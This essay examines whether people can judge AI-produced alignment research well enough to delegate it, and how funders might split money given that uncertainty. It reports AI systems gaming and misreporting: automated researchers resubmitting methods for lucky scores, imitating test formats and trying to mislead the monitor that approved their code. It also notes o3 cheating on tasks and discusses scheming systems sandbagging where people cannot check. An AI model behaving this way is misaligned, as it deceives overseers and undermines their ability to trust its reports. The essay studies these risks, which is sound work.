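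For each problem, the researchers hid one further test from the AI systems. On all ten problems, the method with the best score also beat the original model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the models over several turns of conversation. Improvements from training against only one test did not carry over, which is what Goodhart's law would suggest.

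Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced AI safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems and gave them up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as the paper makes clear, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI systems' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The result still shows how much an automated researcher can gain from a cheap and fairly accurate score. Running an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

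In a smaller experiment closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten problems. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the AI had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had imitated the format of the tests in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. None of the methods reported as the best for a problem came from a flagged attempt. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating by other copies of itself, and a model may miss tricks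 that it too considers legitimate.

These results support Carlsmith's optimism about work that people can measure. They do not answer Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that they do. People chose the ten problems and the tests, and people still have to decide whether a model that does well on those tests would be safe to release.

### Automated researchers on open questions

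In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on research without a score. They gave AI agents the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the question, and they reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

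There were two such papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other about detecting when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and processors for its experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours when the results were disappointing, and then spent days polishing weak negative findings. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

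The agents' mistakes were mostly about interpretation. One agent tried a few ways of using the table model's internal activity to detect unusual data, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". A safety assessment would depend on the same kind of inference, from some tests to a general claim.

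The agents also had AI reviewers, including copies of the same model that saw only the finished paper. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, these copies never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One wrote that trying six measurements did not show that no measurement would work. But the reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of doing better research. The agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool.

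Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this is a generator–verifier gap, since the AI could recognise a bad paper but not write a good one. But they caution that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To test whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, someone would have to give them good papers too, ideally including the ones the human authors wrote.

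The study covers only two questions. Its reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers, but this probably did not change their verdicts, since both papers had obvious faults and exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, which may do better.

The two experiments differed in the size of the task as well as in whether there was a score, so they don't show that AI can do research only when there is one. Designing a 30-minute training method is a smaller task than answering a question that took experts months. For the dispute over judging, it matters more who judged the work. A program could score Chen and colleagues' methods, but Kirgis and colleagues needed people who had already done the same research themselves, and each review took days. Their judgements were reliable,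 but they could produce better work than they were judging, which nobody will be able to do when the work is beyond every human researcher.

### Whether human research has the same problem

Leike argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, and every company would have to solve the problem for itself. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose that properly checking a proposal takes 1,000 hours, as long as writing one, and that one proposal in 20 is good. A company that receives a good proposal can then confirm it in 1,000 hours, while producing a good one itself would take an average of 20,000 hours of writing, plus the time to check each attempt. Human researchers could still convince each other, though it would take a lot of work. They would be stuck only if they couldn't judge proposals reliably with the time and resources they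 had.

Critics also reply that nobody has selected human proposals for looking good while being bad. Carlsmith adds that a reviewer often has good evidence that a colleague was honestly trying to get it right, but may have much less such evidence about an AI system. People's ability to judge human research therefore doesn't show that they can judge AI research of the same quality.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because human research is also under some pressure to look good. Researchers want jobs, funding and publications, and Leike himself noted that academics over-optimise measures such as citation counts. People have developed habits for dealing with this pressure, such as repeating each other's experiments. But a researcher writes a few papers a year and gets feedback slowly, while developers can train an AI system on many thousands of judgements.

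Leike's conclusion could also be true. It would be bad news for human researchers, but that isn't evidence against it, and their long disagreement about conceptual questions suggests that they already have some trouble answering them. Carlsmith raises the possibility that such disagreements would continue even after much more human research, in which case some of the people making the decisions could easily still be wrong.

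If so, a company would not solve the problem by rejecting the AI's proposal and asking its own staff to write one. It would have better evidence that the staff meant well, but it would still have to decide whether their method works on a system that nobody has built.

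## Judging plans and values

To decide whether a safety method will work on a system nobody has built, a researcher has to predict what would happen if her company used the method. Anyone who judges a plan has to make predictions like this and also decide whether the result would be good, which depends on their values as well as the facts.

### Plans too powerful to check

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argued that people could not check any AI plan powerful enough to end the danger from AI. He expected several other organisations to be able to build a world-destroying system within about two years of the first. The first would therefore have to use its own system for a "pivotal act" that stopped the others. His usual example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip companies use to train AI models. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power such an act would take, and doesn't recommend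 doing it.

Yudkowsky argued that if people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they wouldn't need an AI system to plan it. The plan must therefore depend on something the system has worked out and people haven't, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan would do. He added that if people can foresee all the effects of a system's plans in some field, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field, since they couldn't foresee all the effects of plans made even by a human opponent as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. He concluded that no plan could be both strong enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first.

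Yudkowsky gave the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because they didn't know the physical laws the machine relies on. But they could feel the cold air if someone built them one. The example supports his view only when people have to approve a design without trying it, as they would with a plan to destroy the world's GPUs. His wider case also depends on this condition. According to *AGI ruin*, most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the first try that matters, and with unlimited attempts people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

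The argument's weakest step is inferring that people can't check what they don't already know. People can easily confirm some facts they could never have discovered, such as the factors of a huge number or the effect of a new drug on bacteria in a dish. If a plan depends on one such fact, they can test that fact before they act. But confirming that a plan would achieve its goal doesn't reveal its side effects. People need to rule out only the disastrous ones, which they could probably do for a plan that ends with a program checking a proof, but not for one that involves releasing machines that copy themselves.

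### Many small steps instead of one plan

Christiano denied that a pivotal act is necessary. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these contributions would have to be decisive. He also considered pivotal acts politically reckless, because a company powerful enough to control the world's computers could impose a new world order, and governments would see such a company as a threat to their existence.

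He expected the first very powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn something from experiments and failures before then.

Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious fault. If people have to approve the whole plan at once and can't find any of the faults, the plan has a 36% chance of being sound. If they instead carry out one step at a time, notice 90% of the faults and replace each faulty step they find with a sound one, the chance rises to about 90%. But if a fifth of the faults take years to appear and go unnoticed, and people notice 90% of the rest, the chance falls to about 75%.

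One commenter thought Christiano had misunderstood Yudkowsky. On this reading, Yudkowsky meant that a system trained on small tasks will either be too weak for the large project or have acquired a general intelligence that makes it dangerous once it starts the project. Checking the steps would then offer little protection, because the danger would come from the system that carries them out.

Christiano didn't think trial and error would be enough. He wrote that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures. But he thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures might not force them to solve it until it was too late. In a footnote, he added that people can't recognise the consequences of many bad actions for years. By the time the consequences appear, the world may be too complex for people to tell whether they are good or bad.

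Small steps can also add up to an irreversible change. A company might let an AI system order supplies, then manage its computers, then hire staff. The company could undo each decision the next day, but after a few years it might no longer employ anyone who could do the work without the system.

### Good code for the wrong feature

In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a programmer described finding larger decisions harder to judge. The programmer could review a colleague's finished change but often couldn't tell whether it was the right feature, and was even less able to judge whether the company had chosen the right direction for its products. To be confident in the choice of direction, the programmer would want to make it personally.

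Judging even a single step was difficult. If a colleague wrote the next step of something the programmer was building, the programmer was "pretty lost", and even after an explanation would probably have preferred to write it without help.

This complicates Christiano's answer, because a smaller piece of work isn't always easier to judge. A single step makes sense only to someone who knows the plan it belongs to, whereas a reviewer can compare a finished change with its purpose. Dividing a project therefore helps most when each piece has its own testable purpose. Even then, reviewers could judge every change correctly while the company built a product nobody wanted.

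Another participant replied that the programmer's situation was unusual. This participant thought people can more often check something locally without carrying out the whole plan, but admitted that much of the disagreement depended on which case was the exception. Neither gave figures. Local checks are probably more common, since a company reviews thousands of changes for each decision about its direction. But a mistake about direction can waste all of those changes, so we can't tell how much the difficult cases matter by counting them.

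A company can often test a feature on a few customers first, but it can't easily follow two strategies for five years and compare the results.

### When one of a hundred parts fails

Even after a project has failed, people may not learn whose work was bad. Wentworth gives the example of a product made by 100 workers, in which his own part is a backup connector. The product fails if any part is faulty, and it is too expensive to test repeatedly.

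Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of making a faulty part. The product then has a 37% chance of working. If it fails, the chance that Wentworth's part was faulty rises from 1% to 1.6%. The failure would also be weak evidence that any one worker was careless. If one worker's chance of making a mistake were 10% instead of 1%, the product would be only about 5% more likely to fail.

Success is much more informative than failure, because in this example it means that all 100 parts were good. (With a real backup part, success might not show this, since a product can work without using its backup.) But people learning to judge work also need to know which of their approvals were mistaken, and they can learn little about that from a failed project.

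Engineers can do much better when they can swap parts. If exactly one of 100 parts is faulty and they have a good spare for each, they can replace half of the suspect parts, test the product, and repeat with whichever half contains the fault. They will find the faulty part in at most seven tests. But they need a product they can test seven times and 100 spares that somebody has already certified, and Wentworth's example roughly rules these out. Christiano's smaller tasks with quick feedback would avoid the problem by letting people test the parts before combining them, as long as the faults don't come from how the parts work together.

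### Recognising a good situation

Judging a situation that already exists requires no forecasting. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that it is relatively easy to tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good, and much harder to find a way to bring it about.

He was disputing a central claim of *AGI ruin*, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that a system facing situations unlike those in its training will remain competent but stop pursuing what people wanted. Yudkowsky argued that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but bad values that happen to produce good behaviour in training don't get corrected in this way. *A central AI alignment problem* calls this a difficulty that every workable alignment plan will probably have to address.

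Millidge began to doubt the claim when he read a paper on RLHF which conjectured that reward models usually generalise better than the models they help to train. He then gave several reasons to think that judging outcomes is the easier task:

- Reward models work well even though they are often just a small addition to a large language model, and developers put relatively little effort into training them.
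- A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad. It can't treat uncertainty so simply when it has to act.
- Many results in the theory of computation show that checking an answer takes much less work than finding one.
- People rarely mistake bad situations for good ones. They mostly have trouble knowing what they want or achieving it.
- Young children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they are good at getting it.

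He added that people discuss their values constantly, so language models can learn about them from ordinary text.

These reasons vary in strength. The addition can be small because the large model underneath already extracts the text's meaning, so its size is weak evidence of how hard judging is. Like Leike's strict judge, assuming the worst protects against false acceptance, but only when the system detects its own uncertainty. The theory of computation supports the comparison mainly for questions with a precisely written test. Children are good judges of whether they enjoyed a meal, but not of whether their diet will make them ill in 40 years.

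The argument from human problems partly works against Millidge, because he names people not knowing what they want as one of the two main causes of those problems. He treats this as a separate part of the alignment problem, but a person judging an AI system's work can't separate it so easily, since she needs to know what she wants before she can tell whether she is getting it.

Another critic pointed out that even with a fixed set of values, someone still has to work out whether a particular action will have good consequences overall. The researcher could easily tell that a future in which her company's systems stay honest is better than one in which they don't, but she needs to know which of those futures the proposal would lead to. A supporter of Millidge unintentionally illustrated the same difficulty by writing that social reformers find it so easy to see that a rule is wrong that they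 expect creating a better one to be just as easy. Reformers who are right about the existing rule may still be wrong about the one they propose, because nobody has yet lived under it.

An AI system can also understand values without acting on them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle isn't AI systems being confused about what their supervisors want. METR found, for example, that o3 cheated on tasks while knowing that users wouldn't want it to. Millidge's conclusion is compatible with this. He thought it increasingly unlikely that AI systems would fail to understand human values, but said that he didn't completely understand how to instil those values in a system. He also warned that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model could find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

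### Whether people know what they want

The programmer in the 2024 thread, who was unsure about the company's products, argued that people are also often unsure about their own lives. They can't tell whether it was a good decision to move to another country, change jobs or choose particular friends, or whether to put more effort into work or relationships. The programmer wouldn't give any AI system full control of the future, because the programmer doubted being able to tell whether what it did was good or bad.

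The programmer made the doubt more precise with a thought experiment. Suppose someone freezes you at several moments in a single day, and each time an AI system reshapes the universe to satisfy the preferences you had at that moment. Would the resulting universes look alike?

The other participant answered that they would, though with some real differences, because a brain's values don't usually change much in a day. This participant thought values were simpler and less fragile than critics believe. On this account, genes specify only a small part of a person's values, and experience supplies the rest, perhaps 90 to 99% of their complexity. An AI system could then learn values from data, without anyone writing down a complicated formula.

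The 90 to 99% figure is a guess, and the argument doesn't address the programmer's question. If values come mostly from experience, a system may be able to learn them from what people write and do, but that doesn't make people better at checking what it has learned. Someone who can't say whether moving abroad was right will also have trouble saying whether an AI system's advice to move was right. Waiting doesn't fully solve this, because she sees how her life turned out after the move but not how it would have turned out if she had stayed.

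Small differences in values could also matter more when a powerful system acts on them. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that a system optimising for a goal will search unusual situations for ways to score well, and that in these situations the goal often fails to match what people really wanted. It adds that methods based on human feedback assume that people know their values, understand their situation and receive accurate information. The universes in the thought experiment might look alike if the system made only modest improvements, but very different if it pursued each set of preferences as far as possible.

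OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some evidence on whether training data can give a model lasting dispositions. It reports early tests of an extra stage of training on documents chosen to make a model more or less aligned. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour on tests similar to the training material, but the difference faded as the tests became less similar. On more realistic tests of chat and longer tasks, the two kinds of document led to about the same scores. These results are for one model, and OpenAI still hopes that other versions of the method will do better. But the results count against assuming that values a model picks up from text will automatically shape its behaviour elsewhere.

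### What cryptographers learned to look for

Disagreements about values are partly philosophical, and the 2022 discussion of Leike's minimal viable product included an argument about whether people can judge philosophy. Leike had worried that researchers might struggle to convince others of good proposals. A sceptic thought it more likely that people would be too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. The sceptic argued that turning the arguments into mathematics wouldn't help much, because people would still need an informal argument that the mathematical concepts match the ones they care about.

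If people learned to distrust convincing arguments, they would look for counterarguments, which could also have hidden flaws. The sceptic asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking and run the system.

The defender of the premise replied that recognising good work is easier than producing it at each stage of this process, whether the work is a good cipher, an attack on a cipher, a good mathematical definition of security, or a good argument that an existing definition is inadequate. The defender accepted that people often make mistakes, but said that many of the cryptographic failures the sceptic had in mind involved fairly obvious gaps. With cheap AI labour, the defender argued, people would have had a reason to look for something better.

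The sceptic estimated that designing the AES cipher took only about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes a cipher good. Cryptographers still don't know all the possible attacks on AES and can't prove that it is secure. The sceptic suggested that if they ever discovered how to recognise a truly secure cipher, finding one would be trivial compared with the work that led to that discovery.

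The history of DES, an earlier cipher that became a US standard in 1977, supports both of them. Its designers at IBM already knew about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that studies how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. They kept it secret, and academic cryptographers didn't publish the attack until around 1990. Until then, outsiders could study the design but couldn't see why IBM had made some of its choices, and some suspected a deliberate weakness. They could confirm that those choices protected against the attack only once they knew about it.

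The sceptic thought that alignment was harder than cryptography and that philosophy was a better analogy. Cryptographers at least agree on what a successful attack is. If someone can read secret messages without the key, the cipher has failed. Philosophers have no such agreed test, and a counterexample that one considers decisive may not persuade another.

Philosophers do sometimes agree that an idea has failed. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. For example, someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. Most philosophers soon accepted that cases like this refute the definition, which fits the defender's claim that recognising a good objection is easier than inventing one. But they still haven't agreed on a better definition.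 Similarly, the researcher could see why each definition of "safe" or "under human control" fails, but be unable to tell when she has found the right one.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of training on such judgements with an imaginary essay contest. A funder asks for essays on what it is getting wrong about the risk from AI, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the funder thinks. He asked how anyone could use those verdicts to train an AI system whose views were better than the funder's.

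One answer was to judge how a system changes its mind rather than what it concludes. If it responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, and isn't secretly working against humans, people could let it think for a long time and expect to do about as well as if they had done the thinking themselves. Judging changes of mind is easier in some cases, since people can often agree that an argument should have changed someone's mind. But the judges in the contest would presumably think it reasonable to move towards their own view, so they might reward the same mistake in a different form.

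### Late results and unsettled standards

Judgement is harder to improve when feedback arrives late. If a company builds a new system every six months and a flaw takes three years to appear, the company will have used the same method on six systems by the time the flaw appears. Tests on smaller models can give earlier evidence, but only about flaws that those models also have.

Irreversible steps require more accurate judgement beforehand. Someone who moves abroad and regrets it can usually move back, even if she never learns whether staying would have been better. A company that gives an AI system control of its computers may not be able to regain it. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the old system running and giving the new one power gradually, as Christiano's approach would allow, but it must still be able to reverse each step after taking later ones.

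Neither earlier evidence nor the ability to reverse a decision is enough when people haven't settled what would count as success. Two directors could watch the same AI system run their company for ten years, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether they should have let it.

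## What the dispute implies for funding

Funders of alignment research have to decide what to fund before this dispute is settled. If people can judge AI systems' research well, the best use of the money may be to have AI systems do as much of the research as possible. If people can't, funding that work could produce research that is convincing but wrong.

### Which research each view favours

A funder who is confident in the verification premise has good reason to pay for automated alignment research, and for assisted evaluation that extends what people can judge. Leike has argued for this combination since 2022. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the leading AI companies rely on something similar. He said they plan to train models to supervise themselves as they get stronger, give them a good character, and watch them closely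 for bad behaviour. He thought this could work but saw no strong argument that it would.

The premise that judging is easier than doing doesn't justify this plan by itself, because the plan also depends on companies using their automated researchers for alignment. A critic of OpenAI's 2022 plan expected companies to use these systems mostly to build more powerful AI, partly for fear of falling behind each other. Someone can believe that people judge AI-produced research well and still doubt that the plan will make anyone safer.

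Bowkis and colleagues only partly doubt the premise. They conclude that because people judge hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks badly, developers must find a way to train AI systems to do them reliably. They consider assisted evaluation and generalisation the leading candidates. Generalisation means training a system on tasks that people can judge and relying on it to do as well on tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation with problems of graded difficulty. For example, researchers could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the trend to predict how it will do on problems nobody can check. A scheming system would make that prediction unreliable, because it could do well on everything people can check and badly on the rest.

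Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of how generalisation can fail. Around 2022, Google DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Newer models may generalise better, but Irving thinks developers are relying too much on generalisation.

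*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also takes an intermediate view. Its author thinks that having automated researchers tackle the hard parts of alignment is a very good plan, but that people still need to work on those parts too. The automated researcher has to be aligned first, which might require solving some of the hard problems. The research will probably need a lot of human work at that stage, and a company in a race may not have time to leave everything to the end. The author also argues that people who haven't worked on a problem can't give an AI system useful feedback on it. This is close to Wentworth's view that judging takes the expertise to know what to ask, and it is a reason to keep paying human researchers even if AI systems eventually do most of the work.

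The essay recommends interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The author argues that a more capable model can get better at behaving well during tests, but that it isn't clear it would get better at keeping the relevant thoughts out of its internal activity. The author also wants more "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can test whether their methods detect and fix the problem. This is much like Leike's planted flaws, except that the flaw is in a whole model rather than a single answer.

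The more a funder doubts that judging is easier than doing, the stronger the case for funding theory done by people, and for slowing AI progress so that they have time to do it. Wentworth thinks people can't outsource alignment if there is even one necessary property they can't verify. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. RESI, a new institute whose leaders include Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, favours theory. It argues that testing can find failures but can't show that important classes of problem are absent, so it wants to define safety precisely and design systems with guarantees that people can analyse before using them, as cryptographers do. People would still have to judge whether the definition of safety is right.

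Irving also wants AI companies to slow down. Asked when the right time would be, he answered "now", and guessed that fewer than ten people could bring it about by agreeing to it. But he doesn't conclude that people should do all the theory themselves. He is the chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on theory and is investing heavily in automation. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the post announcing it, says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that theory makes more automation possible because it gives people better ways to decide which automated research is promising.

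Irving also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so he is betting on automated alignment research after warning about it. These positions are compatible because if people judge some kinds of research badly, they can either stop delegating it or look for a form of it that they judge better. Resolution is trying the second option. Its founders admit that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that their proofs will describe only simplified models, and that some of the AI systems' mistakes will be very hard to catch.

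### An argument that the premise hardly matters

One of Wentworth's critics thought people should delegate alignment research to AI no matter how hard it is to judge, because aligned AI systems would help align their successors and misaligned ones would leave people little worse off. This argument takes AI progress as fixed and assumes it comes without sudden leaps.

The argument holds even if delegating to misaligned systems does some harm. Suppose that when the first systems are aligned, the chance of aligning the next ones is 80% with delegation and 50% with human research alone. When the first systems are misaligned, the chance is 5% with delegation, because the systems sabotage the research, and 20% without it. If there is a 60% chance that the first systems are aligned, delegation succeeds 50% of the time and human research alone 38%. With these figures, delegation is better whenever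 the first systems have more than a one in three chance of being aligned.

But these numbers depend on how hard judging is. If people could tell whether the first systems were aligned, they would delegate only to aligned ones and succeed 56% of the time. More importantly, the 80% figure depends on an aligned system doing good alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a system that isn't scheming could produce a catastrophically misleading safety assessment. If such mistakes cut the 80% to 45%, delegation would succeed only 29% of the time and would be worse than human research whether or not the first systems were aligned. An aligned system would presumably warn people about its mistakes, but only those it noticed.

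The assumption of gradual progress also matters, because advice from a system twice as smart as people may be very useful for aligning one four times as smart, but much less useful for one a hundred times as smart. Irving expects a sharp change in behaviour as systems pass human level, and notes that all the evidence so far comes from systems below that level.

The critic acknowledged that the difficulty of verification bears on whether to work on slowing AI progress, but didn't consider this central. It is central for a funder, because she can pay for such work. Someone with a few thousand dollars can reasonably treat progress as fixed, but this is much less reasonable for a government or for any of the few people Irving had in mind.

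Even if the argument is right, it is about what to do once capable AI researchers exist. A funder has to spend money before then, and could accept the whole argument and still spend it on finding out whether the first systems are aligned.

### How to split the money

Suppose a funder thinks there is a probability *p* that people can judge alignment research well enough to delegate it. She gives a share *x* of her money to agendas that work only if they can, and the rest to agendas that matter only if they can't. If a share *s* of the money produces an amount *f*(*s*) of useful work, she should choose *x* to maximise

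*p* · *f*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) · *f*(1 − *x*).

Extra money usually achieves less than the money before it. If *f* is a logarithm, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of useful work. The expression is then largest when *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which means that *x* = *p*. If *f* is a square root, four times the money produces twice the work, and the best split satisfies

*x*/(1 − *x*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

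At *p* = 0.7, the funder should give the agendas that need the premise 70% of her money if returns are logarithmic, and about 84% if returns follow a square root.

| Probability that people can judge well enough | Best share, logarithmic returns | Best share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

With square-root returns, the funder doesn't need to get the split exactly right. If *p* is 0.7 and she gives 70% to the likelier side instead of the optimal 84%, she loses only about 1.5% of the expected value. If she gives that side everything, she loses about 8%. A bad estimate of *p* can cause a larger loss, about 28% if she acts on 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.3.

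The model leaves out work that is useful whether or not the premise holds. Interpretability, for example, could help people judge an AI system's research, and could also reveal danger in a system whose research they can't judge. At *p* = 0.7, money for an agenda that needs the premise has a 30% chance of achieving nothing. At equal levels of funding, the funder should therefore prefer work that doesn't need the premise if that work is more than 70% as productive as the other agenda would be if the premise held.

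The model also treats money spent on the wrong agenda as wasted but harmless. If people can't judge the research, automating it could give a company false confidence and lead it to release a dangerous system. Suppose the agendas that need the premise do as much harm when it is false as they do good when it is true. With square-root returns and *p* = 0.7, their best share of the funding falls from 84% to 64%. If the harm is more than about 2.3 times as large as the good, their best share is zero.

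A funder may also do better by learning more about *p* first. If an experiment settled the question, she could give all her remaining money to the right side. With the same returns and the same *p*, an experiment sure to give the right answer is worth up to 42% of her budget, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth up to about 18%. These figures leave out the harm from waiting, which is large if powerful AI systems are only a few years away. They also hold only if the result applies to the systems that matter. Tests with planted flaws are cheap, but they measure only how well people judge the work of existing models.

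The best split applies to the whole field's money, because extra money does less good on an agenda that others already fund well. Suppose AI companies spend $900 million on agendas that need the premise and a foundation has $100 million. Even if the foundation gives all its money to other agendas, 90% of the total still goes to those that need the premise, which is above the 84% target. A foundation that is fairly confident in the premise could therefore reasonably fund only people who doubt it. Resolution's founders make a similar case for staying outside the companies, whose safety research they think has narrowed to too few approaches.

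### What funders support now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

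Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on getting useful work out of AI systems that might be scheming, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

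Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and more philanthropic money may soon follow. That explanation doesn't address whether judging is easier than doing, so readers have to infer any view from its grants, which are spread widely. Among its grantees, Resolution hopes theory will make AI research easier to judge, Redwood plans for AI systems that people can't trust, and Epoch produces data that is useful whichever side is right. This spread looks more like hedging than confidence in either side.

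The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with partners from several countries. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round is worth over £27 million and funds more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them. The one closest to assisted evaluation is from the non-profit LawZero, which is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The others are an economics project on designing rules and incentives for AI systems and a physics-inspired project on making training results more predictable.

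When it announced these grants, AISI promised another round in the summer of 2026. Applications are now closed, and AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It doesn't give a reason. Members of the AISI team that ran the project have since left to start Resolution.

AISI gives only a general reason for the fund, which is that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones. Bowkis and colleagues, who wrote their paper at AISI, partly doubt the premise, but their paper is not the fund's policy.

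OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the £27 million and has come closest to stating a view. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting to fund work that will still be useful "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale." This doesn't address how well people can judge AI research, but it makes sense as a hedge because OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher itself. Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, also support the Alignment Project, but AISI doesn't publish the size of their contributions.

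Another AI company, Thinking Machines, offers credits for its model-training service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on making models safer to release openly, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring risk.

Some money goes to coordination between countries. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures are offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). These countries could, for example, act as neutral parties that verify agreements. Such agreements could help slow AI progress, and slowing it matters more if people can't judge what AI systems produce. But people could support the agreements for many other reasons.

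| Funder | Current sum | View on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | None stated; its grants suggest hedging |
| Alignment Project, all partners | Over £27 million in the first round | None stated, but expects current methods may fail |
| OpenAI, through the Alignment Project | £5.6 million | Wants research that matters if current methods don't scale |
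| Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, through the Alignment Project | Not published | None stated |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | None stated |
| Astralis and Macroscopic | About $10 million | None stated |

These sums exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment research, so they don't show how the whole field divides its money.

### Whether grant-makers can judge the research

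Grant-makers have to judge research that most of them couldn't do. In May 2026, a Coefficient Giving employee tried to recruit more of them in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. In the comments, a team leader at the organization wrote that new graduates are often suitable for the generalist jobs, and that four people hired early in their careers had moved large sums and helped set strategy within 18 months.

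This supports the premise only if the grants were good. But grant-makers can tolerate more mistakes than the researcher with the safety proposal. They mostly choose the best of the available projects, and a bad grant usually just wastes money. Rejecting a good project may do more harm. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now a major training programme for alignment researchers. The letter adds that many of Coefficient Giving's most important grantees didn't look important at first. A funder looking for the next MATS should therefore accept some bad grants to avoid rejecting good projects. This is nearly the opposite of Leike's standard for judges of safety proposals, whom he wanted to avoid false acceptances even if they rejected a lot of good work.

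Besides wasting money, a grant that speeds up a dangerous technology or makes a company too confident in a safety method could do harm that the funder can't undo, so such grants need something closer to certification. One commenter on the recruiting post thought Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight."

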